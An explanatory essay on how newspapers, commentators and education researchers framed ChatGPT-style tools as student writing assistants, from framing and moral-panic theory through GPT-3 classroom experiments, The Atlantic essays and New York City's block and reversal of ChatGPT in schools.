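# How the press and scholars have portrayed ChatGPT-style tools as writing assistants for students

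## What a frame is and how news coverage is studied

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It writes prose on request, and students soon began to use it for coursework. Newspapers, commentators and education researchers have since given conflicting descriptions of it and the similar tools that followed, calling them cheating machines, tutors, writing coaches, ordinary tools like the calculator, and threats to thinking. Communication researchers have concepts for describing what people say about these tools and methods for counting how often they say it. Finding out whether it is true takes other evidence, such as experiments with students.

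### One event, two stories

Take an invented case. A student who has nobody to read her history essay pastes a rough draft into ChatGPT, types "improve this", accepts most of the changes, hands in the result and passes. One newspaper might report it like this:

> A student passed with a history essay that ChatGPT had largely rewritten, and the lecturer never noticed. Colleges that still set take-home essays are rewarding dishonesty and should return to in-person exams.

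Another might write:

> A student with nobody to read her draft asked ChatGPT for help and handed in a clearer essay. Good feedback used to go to those who could pay for it, and colleges should now give everyone the tool.

Both reports fit the facts, but they differ in what communication scholars call the frame. Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that to frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This promotes a certain view of the matter through four functions.

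| Function | Cheating version | Tutoring version |
|---|---|---|
| Defining a problem | A grade no longer shows what the student can do | Some students get no feedback on their writing |
| Naming a cause | A dishonest student, and colleges that set unsupervised essays | The price of human help |
| Judging | The student did wrong and the college let her | The old arrangement was unfair |
| Proposing a remedy | Exams in a hall | Access for everyone |

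Real articles seldom perform all four functions. Entman says that a frame may lack some of them and that many sentences in a text perform none. He also holds that what a text omits can matter as much as what it includes. For example, the cheating version omits that the student wrote her own draft, and the tutoring version omits who wrote most of the final sentences.

Entman's best-known evidence that selection matters comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The safe option was chosen by 72 percent when it was worded as "200 people will be saved", but by only 22 percent when it was worded as "400 people will die". The effect is large, but the question was short and offered no competing account. Newspaper readers bring their own ideas, and Entman warns that finding a frame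 in a text does not show that it influenced anyone.

A single term can frame an issue once people accept it as the normal name for something. Calling the software a "writing assistant," for example, implies that it only helps and that the student is still the author, which is the point in dispute.

### What a text generator can do for a writer

The software behind ChatGPT is a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Given an instruction, it picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. It writes each answer from scratch, so two students who type the same request will usually get different essays that may not exist anywhere else.

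A text generator can correct a student's spelling and grammar, rephrase a clumsy sentence, comment on a weak argument, suggest ideas or an outline, and turn notes into paragraphs. It can also write the whole essay from the teacher's question, leaving the student nothing to write. The same request, "improve this", could produce a few corrected commas or a new essay. A text generator used for any of this is a writing assistant in the broad sense.

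Many disputes about the tools start because people have different kinds of help in mind. A lecturer who calls ChatGPT a cheating machine is probably thinking of students who have it write a whole essay, while a colleague who calls it a better spellchecker is thinking of students who use it to correct their punctuation. Each may be right about that use. Research summaries can also be vague about the kind of help. *The Narrative Construction of Generative AI Efficacy by the Media* (Sun, Ünlü and Johri, 2025) lists "boosting academic writing" among the benefits that earlier studies had claimed for ChatGPT in higher education, a phrase that could cover almost anything from correcting punctuation to writing the whole paper. Some disagreement would remain even if everyone specified the kind of help, because someone who believes that students work out what they think by writing will object to AI-generated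 outlines as well as essays.

### Agenda-setting

A frame concerns how the news presents a subject. Agenda-setting is the theory that the press influences which subjects people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested it during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and found that the voters' main concerns matched the subjects that received the most news coverage. The match alone does not show that coverage shaped the voters' concerns, since editors also respond to their readers' interests. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (Iyengar and colleagues, 1982) listed the direction of cause among the points that later research had left in dispute.

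In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) judged the evidence for agenda-setting theory, which two of them had founded, to be mixed but favourable overall. The support was strongest for issues that most people do not experience directly, such as foreign policy. If that holds for education, coverage of ChatGPT should influence legislators and taxpayers more than lecturers, who see students' essays first-hand.

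One of their examples shows why the amount of coverage is a poor guide to the size of a problem. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2 percent to more than a third, while the crime rate was falling. Public concern tracked crime stories in Texas newspapers, with a correlation of 0.70 for all crime stories and 0.78 for those that presented crime as a threat to the average person.

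That second figure belongs to second-level agenda-setting, the study of the attributes that news attaches to a subject. Some scholars consider this the same thing as framing. Others object that a frame contains reasoning, and the objection seems sound. "Fast" and "free" are attributes of ChatGPT, whereas "Colleges should bring back exams because nobody can trust a take-home essay" is an argument with a cause and a remedy.

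### Moral panics and Orben's cycle

Several writers suggested in 2023 and 2024 that ChatGPT might become the object of the next moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made that term famous in 1972 with a book about the British reaction to seaside fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. The usual test for a panic came later, from Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, whose five marks Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out:

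- concern: worry about some group or conduct rises, as polls, coverage or lobbying show;
- hostility: people come to treat those they blame as enemies of respectable society;
- consensus: society, or a good part of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious;
- disproportion: the worry exceeds what the actual harm would justify;
- volatility: the episode erupts suddenly and does not last.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, adds to the list that a moral panic involves soul-searching about values and that those who raise the alarm treat the conduct as a symptom of something larger. For example, a columnist might treat one chatbot-written essay as a sign of declining effort in a whole generation.

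Disproportion is the hardest element of a moral panic to establish. Researchers can track concern or hostility in polls and newspapers, but to call a reaction excessive they have to know the size of the harm. For ChatGPT, that means knowing how many students cheat with it and how it affects their learning. Garland adds that people are usually reacting to a possible threat and a moral injury as well as to measurable harm, and no statistic can determine what response those deserve. The label "moral panic" nearly always comes from sceptical outsiders, who can be mistaken. Garland cites Philip Jenkins, the author of several books on moral panics, who set out to show that alarm about child pornography on the internet was overblown but concluded that the problem was real and neglected. Critcher reports that Cohen himself insisted that an exaggerated reaction does not mean there is no problem.

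New media have long attracted this sort of alarm. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded from a study of several hundred American children that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben (2020), a psychologist, argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that such episodes recur in a cycle of four stages. In the first, panic creation, people see a new technology as a force that changes society by itself, and connect it with a problem they already worry about. In the second, political outsourcing, politicians gain by showing concern and pass the search for answers to scientists. In the third, wheel reinvention, researchers have no theory that covers earlier technologies, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the new technology harms children, and only gradually ask which children, which content and which uses. In the fourth,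 their answers arrive too late to guide policy, a newer technology takes over the public's attention, and the cycle restarts.

The cycle only partly fits text generators. Orben's main examples, from radio and comic books to social media, are things children use in their free time, and the fears concern health and behaviour. Students use text generators for work that schools set and grade, which gives teachers a practical stake they never had in radio drama. A recurring pattern of worry also doesn't prove that each worry is false. Orben discusses an argument for acting early, which is that by the time a technology's bad effects are plain, people have built so much around it that controlling it has become slow and expensive.

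These theories at least yield predictions that researchers can test by measuring news coverage. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, reasoned that if a panic about ChatGPT was forming in the Netherlands in 2023, news coverage of it should increase and become more negative over the year.

### How researchers measure coverage

Researchers who measure news coverage start by searching for articles. Sun and colleagues searched a news database for articles from November 2022 to October 2024 that contained "ChatGPT" together with "higher education", "university" or "college", and got 3,313. They removed articles with the same title, which left 1,648, and then copies that had appeared under other titles, on other dates or in other publications, which left 400. Finally, they discarded articles that did not really discuss ChatGPT's role in American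 higher education, which left 198, including 56 from university-affiliated outlets.

Each of these steps affects what the count means. A search for the product's name misses articles that refer only to "AI" or "chatbots". Removing duplicates suits a study of what journalists wrote, but it is an awkward choice for a study of agenda-setting, the theory Sun and colleagues used, because agenda-setting works through repetition. A story printed in forty papers reaches far more people than a story printed in one, yet each counts once after duplicates are removed.

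Researchers then code the texts, which means sorting them by fixed rules. In the traditional method, researchers write down the rules, two or more people apply them separately, and a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha measures how well they agree (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce). Coders can easily agree on whether an article mentions plagiarism. They find it harder to agree on whether it blames the student or the college, which is what researchers need to know to study frames. Hand coding is also slow, so many researchers use software for large collections.

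A topic model groups texts by the words they share. The common version, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. If an article is 70 percent topic A and 30 percent topic B, and "exam" has a probability of 0.02 in A and 0.001 in B, then the expected share of "exam" in the article is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143, or about 14 words in a thousand. The software estimates the topics and mixtures that would best account for the words in all the articles. People still make two large decisions, which are how many topics to use and what to name each one after reading its typical words and articles. Sun and colleagues compared models with five to ten topics and settled on six.

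This kind of topic model ignores word order, so it treats "The college accused the student" and "the student accused the college" as the same sentence. The two invented reports about the history essay share words such as "student", "essay", "draft" or "colleges" with each other and with hundreds of other articles, and could easily land in one topic. That topic would identify their subject but not their frames, which are positions on the subject.

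Researchers use sentiment scores to try to capture the position, or at least its tone. The simplest kind counts words from ready-made lists of positive and negative terms. The choice of list matters a good deal. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021), in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using 'off-the-shelf' dictionaries*, applied 37 such scores to one large body of news and showed that a researcher could get a wide range of results from it.

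Dubèl and colleagues used a trained language model instead. They picked out every sentence that mentioned ChatGPT, machine-translated it from Dutch into English, and had the model classify it as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT. On 100 sentences that a person also coded, the alpha between person and model was 0.78, which is respectable. An article's score is the share of these sentences that are positive minus the share that are negative, so it runs from −1 to 1. An article with five positive, three negative and two neutral sentences about ChatGPT scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

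An article with two positive sentences and eight neutral ones also scores 0.2, as does one with six positive and four negative, though the first might be a calm explainer and the second a furious argument. The score gives a headline the same weight as an aside in the last paragraph. Entman long ago criticized coders who add up positive and negative messages in this way and ignore how prominent each one is. The score also measures only the attitude toward the software, so "ChatGPT wrote a flawless essay in ten seconds" counts as praise even though it could open a story about cheating.

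The scoring model can also be weak. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on articles they had labelled by hand, 15 positive and 15 negative. There was no neutral label, so a balanced report had to be classed as positive or negative. They held back 30 percent of the articles, or nine, for testing and reported an accuracy of 88.89 percent, which is eight out of nine. One more mistake would have lowered the accuracy to 78 percent.

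None of this measures readers, but moral panic theory makes claims about them, so Dubèl and colleagues also surveyed Dutch adults several times during 2023 and estimated each person's exposure to news about ChatGPT. For each outlet, they multiplied the number of days a week a person used it by the number of its recent articles on ChatGPT and by the tone of those articles, then added up the results. They concede that this only approximates what people read. A subscriber who skips every story about ChatGPT gets the same score as one who reads them all.

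## Machine-written essays before ChatGPT

Many of the arguments about ChatGPT predate its release. On 28 November 2022, two days before the chatbot came out, The Guardian's *Now AI can write students’ essays for them* (2022) warned of "machines optimised for cheating" on school and university papers. By then a few teachers had been setting assignments with ChatGPT's predecessors for up to two years. The belief that students lose something when they stop writing is decades older.

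### Writing as a way of learning

Emig (1977), in *Writing as a Mode of Learning*, called writing a "unique" way to learn, different in kind from listening, reading and talking. A writer uses hand, eye and language at once, and can reread the text and correct the thinking behind it. Writing is slower than talking, which leaves time to return to an earlier point. The writer also has to state how the ideas connect, because the reader is usually absent and cannot ask questions. For example, a student writing about bread prices and riots in the French Revolution has to decide whether one caused the other, while in conversation she could mention both without connecting them.

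Emig took most of this from psychologists such as Lev Vygotsky and Jerome Bruner. She measured nothing herself, which she knew was a weakness. She warned that writing as a central academic activity "may not long endure" unless research showed what learners lose by not writing.

Linda Flower and John Hayes's 1981 model describes writing as three processes: planning, translating (turning ideas into sentences) and reviewing. Thomson (2026) explains in *the process of writing* that these are not stages. A writer may plan in the middle of a sentence, or revise an idea before writing any of it down. If that is right, a student who plans an essay and has a text generator write it also hands over some of the planning, because she never writes the sentence that would have shown her the plan was wrong. Hayes later revised the model in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, removing planning and reviewing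 as separate processes and adding motivation.

*The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (2020), a meta-analysis by Steve Graham and two colleagues, pools the results of 56 experiments on whether pupils learn more when lessons include writing about the material. Pupils who wrote learned more, by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the gain was almost the same in all three subjects. If test scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil who wrote would outscore about 62 percent of those who did not, compared with 50 percent if writing had no effect. The gain is worthwhile but modest for something called "unique". In *The Writing Effect*, an essay on this research, the commentator Wexler adds that 18 percent of the studies, or about ten, found that writing had a negative effect.

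The evidence that essays in particular help students learn is weaker. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023), a German summary of the meta-analysis, lists a larger effect of 0.42 for argumentative texts, the kind closest to a college essay, but this figure comes from only seven studies and has a margin of error from 0.17 to 0.67. Graham and colleagues found no feature of the writing activities that made a reliable difference, so their results give no reason to think that a long essay teaches more than a short summary. The experiments tested schoolchildren and compared writing with not writing; experiments on students who write with ChatGPT came later.

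*Trends in Research on Writing as a Learning Activity*, by Klein and Boscolo, reports that researchers once thought producing text inherently made people think, but now see writing to learn as an activity that writers regulate for themselves. If so, a student can learn little even from writing every word of an essay, and might learn a good deal by struggling with a machine's draft. Some teachers were acting on that last possibility well before ChatGPT.

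### Teachers try GPT-2 and GPT-3

ChatGPT's predecessors, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), were language models that continued whatever text a user typed. On 8 September 2020 the Guardian ran an opinion piece by GPT-3 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The headline overstated GPT-3's role. In *A Robot Wrote This Entire Article*, a post to a scholars' mailing list, Gloning (2022) pointed out that the newspaper's editors had made the piece from eight different GPT-3 texts. Futurism reported that the Guardian disclosed this only in the small print at the end, and that experts complained the presentation could mislead the public. The editors said the piece had taken less time to edit than many by humans. If a student had combined eight outputs in the same way, her lecturer would have had to decide whose essay it was.

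That autumn Paul Fyfe, who teaches English at North Carolina State University, asked first-year honours students to "cheat" on their final papers. *The Term Paper Turing Test* describes the assignment, which Fyfe repeated each year with newer software. In the GPT-3 version, students work the model's sentences into the first three sections of a paper without marking them, and try to keep their professor from noticing. They write the last section without the model, on how the process felt and whether the paper is still theirs, and attach a copy with the model's words highlighted. Fyfe reports that some students trusted their own voices more afterwards, while others wanted to find more uses for the software. Few thought they could or should produce an essay automatically.

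The trade publication Inside Higher Ed reported in autumn 2022 that 87 percent of Fyfe's students had found this far more complicated than writing the paper themselves. They had also noticed that the software made up experts and quotes. The percentage is less impressive than it looks because the seminar enrols 20 students and their task was harder than ordinary cheating. They had to blend in the machine's prose well enough to fool a professor who was looking for it. A student who wants only a passing grade from a busy marker can skip most of that work.

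Other teachers got similar results with easier tasks. Krause (2023), in *The "AI" Writing Project*, had English majors at Eastern Michigan University write up to 750 words on any topic with GPT-3's help, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Some, "perhaps most", thought the software was more trouble than it was worth, but others got useful advice from it.

In an October 2022 article for Inside Higher Ed, S. Scott Graham described having his rhetoric students write 22 essays on local issues with as much help from software as possible. He thought the best deserved about a C, and several cited professors and student organisations that did not exist. To reach the 1,800-word minimum, students regularly generated 5,000 to 10,000 words and sometimes 25,000. The strongest writers also produced the strongest machine essays, because they knew what to ask for and what to fix. Graham concluded that cheating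 this way was too much work to catch on, and that full robot writing would probably always be "just around the corner".

ChatGPT came out five weeks later, and the forecast proved wrong. Most of Graham's students had used free programs, which he admitted were weaker than the best ones, and he wrongly assumed that machine writing would always take as much work as it did with these. The 87 percent in Fyfe's class calls for the same caution, because both teachers recorded how hard it was to write with the tools of the time, and we can learn little about later tools from that.

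### Sharples's warnings

Mike Sharples, an educational technologist at the Open University in Britain, took the threat more seriously. He was looking for ways to promote a book on story-writing machines when he realised that students could use the same kind of software for their essays. His Twitter thread about it drew 43,000 engagements. He developed the argument in a blog post, *New AI tools that can write student essays require educators to rethink* (2022), and in several later articles.

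Sharples (2022) gives the fullest account in *Automated Essay Writing*. He gave GPT-3 the opening words of an essay criticising "learning styles", the theory that each person learns best in a particular way. GPT-3 completed a short essay that he judged mediocre to good, with correct spelling, a clear claim and a study to support it. Two plagiarism checkers rated the text over 95 percent original. But the journal article the essay cited did not exist, and Sharples could find no trace of the study.

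He then asked GPT-3 whether a human or a computer had written the essay. The reply was that a computer was more likely, and the reply about the introduction to one of his own papers was similar. Sharples expected a "futile" arms race in which any good detector would meet an equally good generator. One question to a program not built for detection is weak evidence for that, but he also cited a 2021 study in which people recognised machine-written text no better than chance. In a small test he described, college professors graded a mixture of human and GPT-3 essays without knowing that a machine had written any. The GPT-3 essays got a C in research methods, a B-minus in law and a failing grade in creative writing. Graham had put his students' best efforts at about a C, so the two men roughly agreed on quality. Sharples was worried because a passable essay now took seconds.

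Teachers could automate their feedback too. In *AI now writes essays*, Sharples (2022) had GPT-3 review an essay it had written. Its comments were reasonable but missed that the essay's reference was invented. Sharples wrote that "Nobody learns, nobody gains" if students generate their essays and teachers generate the feedback.

Yet he did not want the software banned, and he did not go as far as the commentators who declared the essay dead once ChatGPT arrived. He suggested that teachers generate several essays on a topic and have students criticise them and write better ones, or that a student and the program take turns adding paragraphs to a story. For assessment, he proposed individual research projects with a report, feedback from the teacher and a written reflection on that feedback. These ideas were sensible, but he did not report trying any of them.

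### Spellcheckers, essay mills, Wikipedia and calculators

People judged the new software by comparing it with writing aids they already knew. Word processors had long offered what specialists called "automated writing assistance", which, according to *Generative AI in first year writing* (2025), meant checking spelling, grammar and style. In *AI-Based Text Generation and the Social Construction of “Fraudulent Authorship”* (2022), the writing scholar Chris Anson used a similar phrase for software that could write a whole essay. He had GPT-3 compose one on vaccine hesitancy in about four seconds and called GPT-3 an effective "writing assistant". *ChatGPT and student assessment*, a blog proposal from early 2023, described ChatGPT as only a small step beyond the spelling and grammar checkers that students were already expected to use.

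Sharples saw GPT-3 as different in kind from spelling and style checkers. He told Crawford (2022), in *AI writing has entered a new dimension*, that checkers make writing more accurate but interrupt its flow, whereas GPT-3 helps with the flow but does nothing for accuracy or logic. He seems to be right about the difference, because students must write a sentence before a spellchecker can check it, while GPT-3 can write the sentence for them.

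A wholly generated essay more closely resembles one bought from an essay mill, a business that writes students' assignments for a fee. Anson thought that handing in a generated essay would technically be contract cheating, like submitting a hired writer's paper, because plagiarism means taking another author's words and a computer is not usually considered an author. Sharples found mills charging up to £400 for a 20-page essay, but he put the cost of a GPT-3 essay at one US cent in one article and 50 cents in another. At the rate he quoted, 6 cents for about 750 words, a 3,000-word essay would have cost 24 cents. He said that such systems "democratise cheating". Buying essays was not rare even at the mills' prices. He cited a 2018 review in which 15.7 percent of students surveyed admitted to paying someone for an assignment.

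The comparison with essay mills holds only when the machine does all the work. Anson imagined a biology student who carries out an experiment, enters the correct results and has GPT-3 write the lab report. One instructor might accept the report because the course is meant to teach experimental method, while another might send the student to the conduct office because the course is also meant to teach scientific writing. The software and the student's conduct are the same in both cases, so instructors could not settle the matter by listing forbidden tools without also explaining the assignment's purpose.

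Wikipedia raised a different worry, that students would copy from or trust an encyclopedia anyone can edit. But a teacher can find a copied passage with a search engine, and a student can follow an article's footnotes to check that the sources exist. Sharples's generated essay lacked both safeguards, because its sentences appeared nowhere else and its one footnote did not lead to a real source.

Optimists' favourite comparison was with the calculator. Sharples wrote that students had adopted devices such as pocket calculators, mobile phones and translation software, which schools had first ignored, then resisted and finally accepted. Ted Underwood, an English professor at the University of Illinois, told Inside Higher Ed that policing students' use of language models would be like micromanaging calculators in a maths class when the teacher could be moving on to more advanced maths. Neither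 offered evidence of how calculators had affected students' arithmetic.

Their comparison assumes that the machine takes over a routine step and leaves the student a harder and more valuable one. This is plausible for spelling, but less so for whole paragraphs if Emig was right and composing them is part of the learning. The comparison also assumes that there will always be a harder step left. In 2022 Sharples said that writing clear, accurate prose to inform or persuade was beyond current AI, but text generators have since taken over much of that work.

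Calculators are also more reliable than GPT-3 was, although better software can narrow that gap. It is harder to remove the difference in how much of a student's thinking a teacher can see. When pupils use a calculator for the long division in a word problem, they still have to choose which numbers to divide, and their written working shows whether they understood the question. With a finished essay from home, the teacher cannot see whether the student or the machine chose the argument.

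## Headlines and school bans, December 2022 to May 2023

Within ten days of ChatGPT's release, the American magazine The Atlantic published two essays, "The College Essay Is Dead" and "The End of High-School English", on how the tool would affect student writing. Writers were still quoting these headlines in 2025. One of the essays is mostly about another subject, and both are less certain than their headlines.

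### Two essays in The Atlantic

Stephen Marche, a novelist who used to teach Shakespeare, opens *The College Essay Is Dead* (2022) with a paragraph on learning styles and asks readers to grade it before revealing that a machine wrote it. He writes that the paragraph "reads like filler, but so do most student essays," and leans towards a B+.

This sample came from the essay that Sharples had generated with GPT-3 earlier in the year, not from ChatGPT. Marche tells readers that the whole essay is available with references, but doesn't mention that the journal article it cites does not exist. A lecturer who looked up the article would probably not have given the essay a B+.

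Marche also cites a tweet by Kevin Bryan, a professor at the University of Toronto, who said that nobody could set take-home exams any more because the chatbot's answers were better than the average MBA's. He also cites a student in New Zealand who admitted to a student newspaper in May to using AI for essays. The student did the reading and went to the lectures but felt penalised for not writing eloquently. Using AI did not feel like cheating to the student, because the university's rules only forbade getting "somebody else" to do the work.

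Most of the essay concerns the divide between the humanities and engineering. Marche wants computer scientists to study history, ethics and the philosophy of language. He wants literary scholars to learn how language models work, partly because the models could help them date old texts or fill gaps in damaged ones. He does not propose that colleges stop setting essays or suggest what they might set instead. He predicts that academia will need ten years to face the problem, though the largest school district in the United States acted within about a month. He allows two years for students to work out the software, three for professors to notice, and five for administrators to decide what to do.

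*The End of High School English* (Herman, 2022) makes a claim close to its headline, that ChatGPT "may signal the end of writing assignments altogether". Daniel Herman, who teaches at a high school in Berkeley, California, spent a few days trying prompts and judged the results better than most of the writing an average teacher sees. This was one experienced teacher's opinion, and he knew that a machine had written the texts.

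Herman divided pupils into those still learning grammar, those working on argument and organisation, and a few who could attend to tone and rhythm. He suggested that if software handles the basics, perhaps every pupil can start in the top group. S. Scott Graham's class experiment that autumn gives some reason to doubt this, since the strongest writers also got the best essays out of the software. Herman thought it shortsighted to switch to handwritten or in-class essays, because teachers should first ask whether the assignments were still worth doing. He could not decide whether ChatGPT was more like the calculator, which spares people tedium, or the player piano, which leaves out human feeling.

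Jacobs (2023), in *Let AI do it*, reports that by the following September he had decided to move his classes from writing to reading, with a whole semester on *Moby-Dick*. One of his students had spent weeks on a paper about whaling and global capitalism. The day before it was due, the student watched ChatGPT produce a similar one in seconds.

Later writers often cited the headlines and left out the proposals. In his New York Times column *Don't Ban ChatGPT in Schools. Teach With It* (2023), Kevin Roose linked to Marche's essay as an example of publications declaring that ChatGPT had killed homework. Sidorkin's brief on the "moral panic" over ChatGPT, *AI in Education in the Media* (2025), calls Marche's headline "emphatic, fear-inducing" and omits his call for collaboration. However, a writing teacher replying to Marche and Herman in Inside Higher Ed argued that neither essay was really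 about the death of the essay. That is fair to Marche but too kind to Herman, who seriously doubted that most pupils still needed to learn the basics of writing.

### Writing teachers blame the assignments

Steven Krause, who was finishing marking his students' GPT-3 projects, called the two essays' prediction "nonsense", at least for the time being. In *AI Can Save Writing by Killing "The College Essay"*, he complains that Marche and Herman make the software sound like the computer on the Starship Enterprise, which delivers whatever the captain orders. None of his GPT-3 prompts had produced more than about two usable paragraphs. He asked ChatGPT twice for a 1,000-word essay on insanity in *Hamlet*, and both results fell well short of that length and read as if a robot had written them. He thought a student who wanted to cheat would do better to search Google for an existing paper.

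Krause also argued that ChatGPT threatens courses that only assign writing much more than courses that teach it, an argument that does not depend on how good the software is. Teachers who only assign writing set a topic and a word count and collect the result. Teaching writing means discussing audience and purpose, reading drafts, and having students comment on each other's work and revise their own. Krause admitted that the technology was improving "alarmingly fast", and thought it would be a very good thing if that pushed teachers from assigning to teaching.

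John Warner, a former college writing instructor who wrote *Why They Can't Write*, was harsher about the schools. In *ChatGPT Can't Kill Anything Worth Preserving*, he hoped that high-school English really was finished, if that meant courses in which pupils fill in templates such as the five-paragraph essay. He estimated that ChatGPT's answer to a sample question from the Advanced Placement literature exam, which American pupils take for college credit, would get the top score, because the graders ignore whether the content is true. Unlike Krause, he did not expect teachers to stay ahead of the software by designing better questions.

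Warner argued that schools had taught students to care only about grades. As evidence, he said he used to ask new classes whether they would accept an A for everyone in exchange for no meetings, assignments or feedback. The first time, 60 to 65 percent said yes, and six or seven years later 85 percent did. The answers were hypothetical and came only from his own classes, and many people would accept a free A even in a good course.

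Warner's remedy was to grade the writing process by collecting drafts, asking students why they made their choices and talking to each of them about the work. This takes a lot of time. He cites a recommended maximum of 45 writing students per instructor, and says he never had fewer than 65 and sometimes had more than 150.

The teacher in Inside Higher Ed wrote about a group that the debate had ignored, the "developmental" writers who struggle with grammar or organisation. Students whose essays have only ever come back with corrections have the most reason to hand in a chatbot's correct, dull prose. When the teacher gave ChatGPT a college-application question about gratitude, it produced a competent story about a lift to the airport, which nobody would want to finish. Two ungrammatical sentences by a real student, about nature as a place far from "the pollution of the everyday life we live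 in", were more interesting. The teacher warned that students would turn to chatbots if their instructors valued correctness above everything else.

Warner had called ChatGPT "a bullshitter". Colm O'Shea (2023), who teaches writing at New York University, argues the same point in *Thank you ChatGPT for exposing the banality of undergraduate essays*, published in Times Higher Education in February, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. Even someone who says only true things can be bullshitting, if they took no care in arriving at them. O'Shea considers ChatGPT a perfect example because it assembles what people are likely to say about a subject without any insight into it.

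On this definition, a more accurate chatbot could still be a bullshitter, and so could a person. Marche's remark about filler worried O'Shea because it suggested that professors already expected students to write this way. O'Shea wanted smaller classes, more live discussion, and essays in the exploratory spirit of Montaigne, who invented the form. A reader commented below the article that perhaps only a small fraction of students could write like that, and that few professors would know how to teach it.

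These replies shift the blame from dishonest students to schools that set poor work, and present ChatGPT as exposing that problem rather than causing harm. They may well be right about the schools, but the claim that ChatGPT "can't kill anything worth preserving" goes further than the evidence. In their 2020 meta-analysis, Steve Graham and his colleagues found no feature of writing tasks that reliably mattered, so dull assignments may teach something too.

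### New York City's block and reversal

On 3 January 2023, Chalkbeat reported in *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* that New York City's students and teachers could no longer open the chatbot on the school system's devices or internet connection. Department spokeswoman Jenna Lyle told Government Technology, for *New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT*, that the department had blocked it in December after schools asked it to.

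Lyle said the block was meant to address harm to students' learning and the safety and accuracy of the content. She added that a tool for quick answers "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". Her statement did not mention cheating. Journalists added that explanation from the wider debate, and by May Education Week (2023) was giving student cheating as the district's reason. The block could do very little about cheating, since pupils could still use ChatGPT at home or on their phones. It makes more sense as a decision about what schools should offer, although Lyle cited no evidence that the chatbot harmed learning.

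"Ban" was also a strong word for it. Individual schools could ask for access, for example to study the technology.

Critics responded immediately. Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, told Chalkbeat that people had said the same about Google 15 or 20 years earlier. He blamed schools for training pupils to work for points on a marking scheme. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Don't ban chatbots in classrooms* (2023) quoted Lyle's line about critical thinking and replied, "We disagree; it can and should."

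Roose's column of 12 January made the fullest case against bans. He argued that they would not work, since pupils had other devices and ChatGPT had given him five plausible ways round a block. He also thought the chatbot could help teachers, and that pupils would need to know how to use such programs as adults. His main classroom example came from Cherie Shields, an English teacher in Oregon. Her pupils used ChatGPT to outline essays comparing two short stories, then put their laptops away and wrote the essays by hand. Shields said this had deepened their understanding of the stories. Roose reported no comparison with pupils who planned their own essays, which matters if planning is part of the thinking.

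Roose was more wary of take-home work than his headline suggests. He wanted schools to treat ChatGPT like a calculator for the rest of the year, allowing it for some tasks and assuming that pupils were using it whenever they were unsupervised. Teachers could then use the summer to replace take-home exams with in-class tests. In practice, he had given up on the unsupervised essay as proof of what a pupil could do, much as Marche had in his headline.

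Other districts were split. Los Angeles had blocked ChatGPT in December to "protect academic honesty" while it weighed the risks and benefits, and a Seattle spokesman told Roose that his district had done the same that month, "along with five other cheating tools." These dates make it doubtful that New York set off the bans, though some reports implied it did. Of the eight other large districts listed in Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*, only Los Angeles and Baltimore County had blocked the site, while Chicago, Philadelphia and four more had not. Outside the United States, Sidorkin lists bans at Australian state schools, the French university Sciences Po and RV University in India. A list of bans leaves out places without them, which were the majority in Chalkbeat's small sample.

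New York was already reconsidering its ban in February, when the schools chancellor, David Banks, talked of finding the right "guardrails", according to City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023). Banks announced the change of course on 18 May in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* (2023). He explained that the department had put ChatGPT on a list of restricted sites, along with YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, because of "potential misuse" and teachers' concerns. He counted more than 1,000 news articles about this since January. He wrote that the "knee-jerk fear and risk" had overlooked the technology's potential and the fact that pupils would work in a world that used it.

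Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After 'Knee-Jerk' Ban* (2023) applied "knee-jerk" to the ban, whereas Banks had used it to describe the fear and also wrote that "initial caution was justified". He attributed the reversal to talks with technology companies and with the city's own teachers, some of whom were already using the software. At one middle school in Queens, pupils asked ChatGPT questions and checked the answers, and teachers tried it for lesson plans and grading. Banks promised a toolkit and examples for other schools. In October the city announced an AI Policy Lab, which Alyson Klein called "quite a turnabout" in *180 Degree Turn* (2023).

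Neither the block nor the reversal was based on measurements of how ChatGPT affected pupils' learning. By May the department had five months of experience, but Banks reported only anecdotes from it.

In March, media literacy scholars wrote in Salon (2023) that ChatGPT had created "a moral panic" in higher education. Whether that description was accurate depended partly on how many students were cheating with the chatbot.

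### Three polls of college students

A claim circulated that 30 percent of American college students had used ChatGPT for written homework. It came from a survey commissioned by Intelligent.com, a website that compares degree programmes. The online survey company Pollfish questioned 1,000 students aged 18 to 25 at four-year colleges on 18 and 19 January. Campus Reform reported the result in *Students are cheating with the new chatbot, survey shows*.

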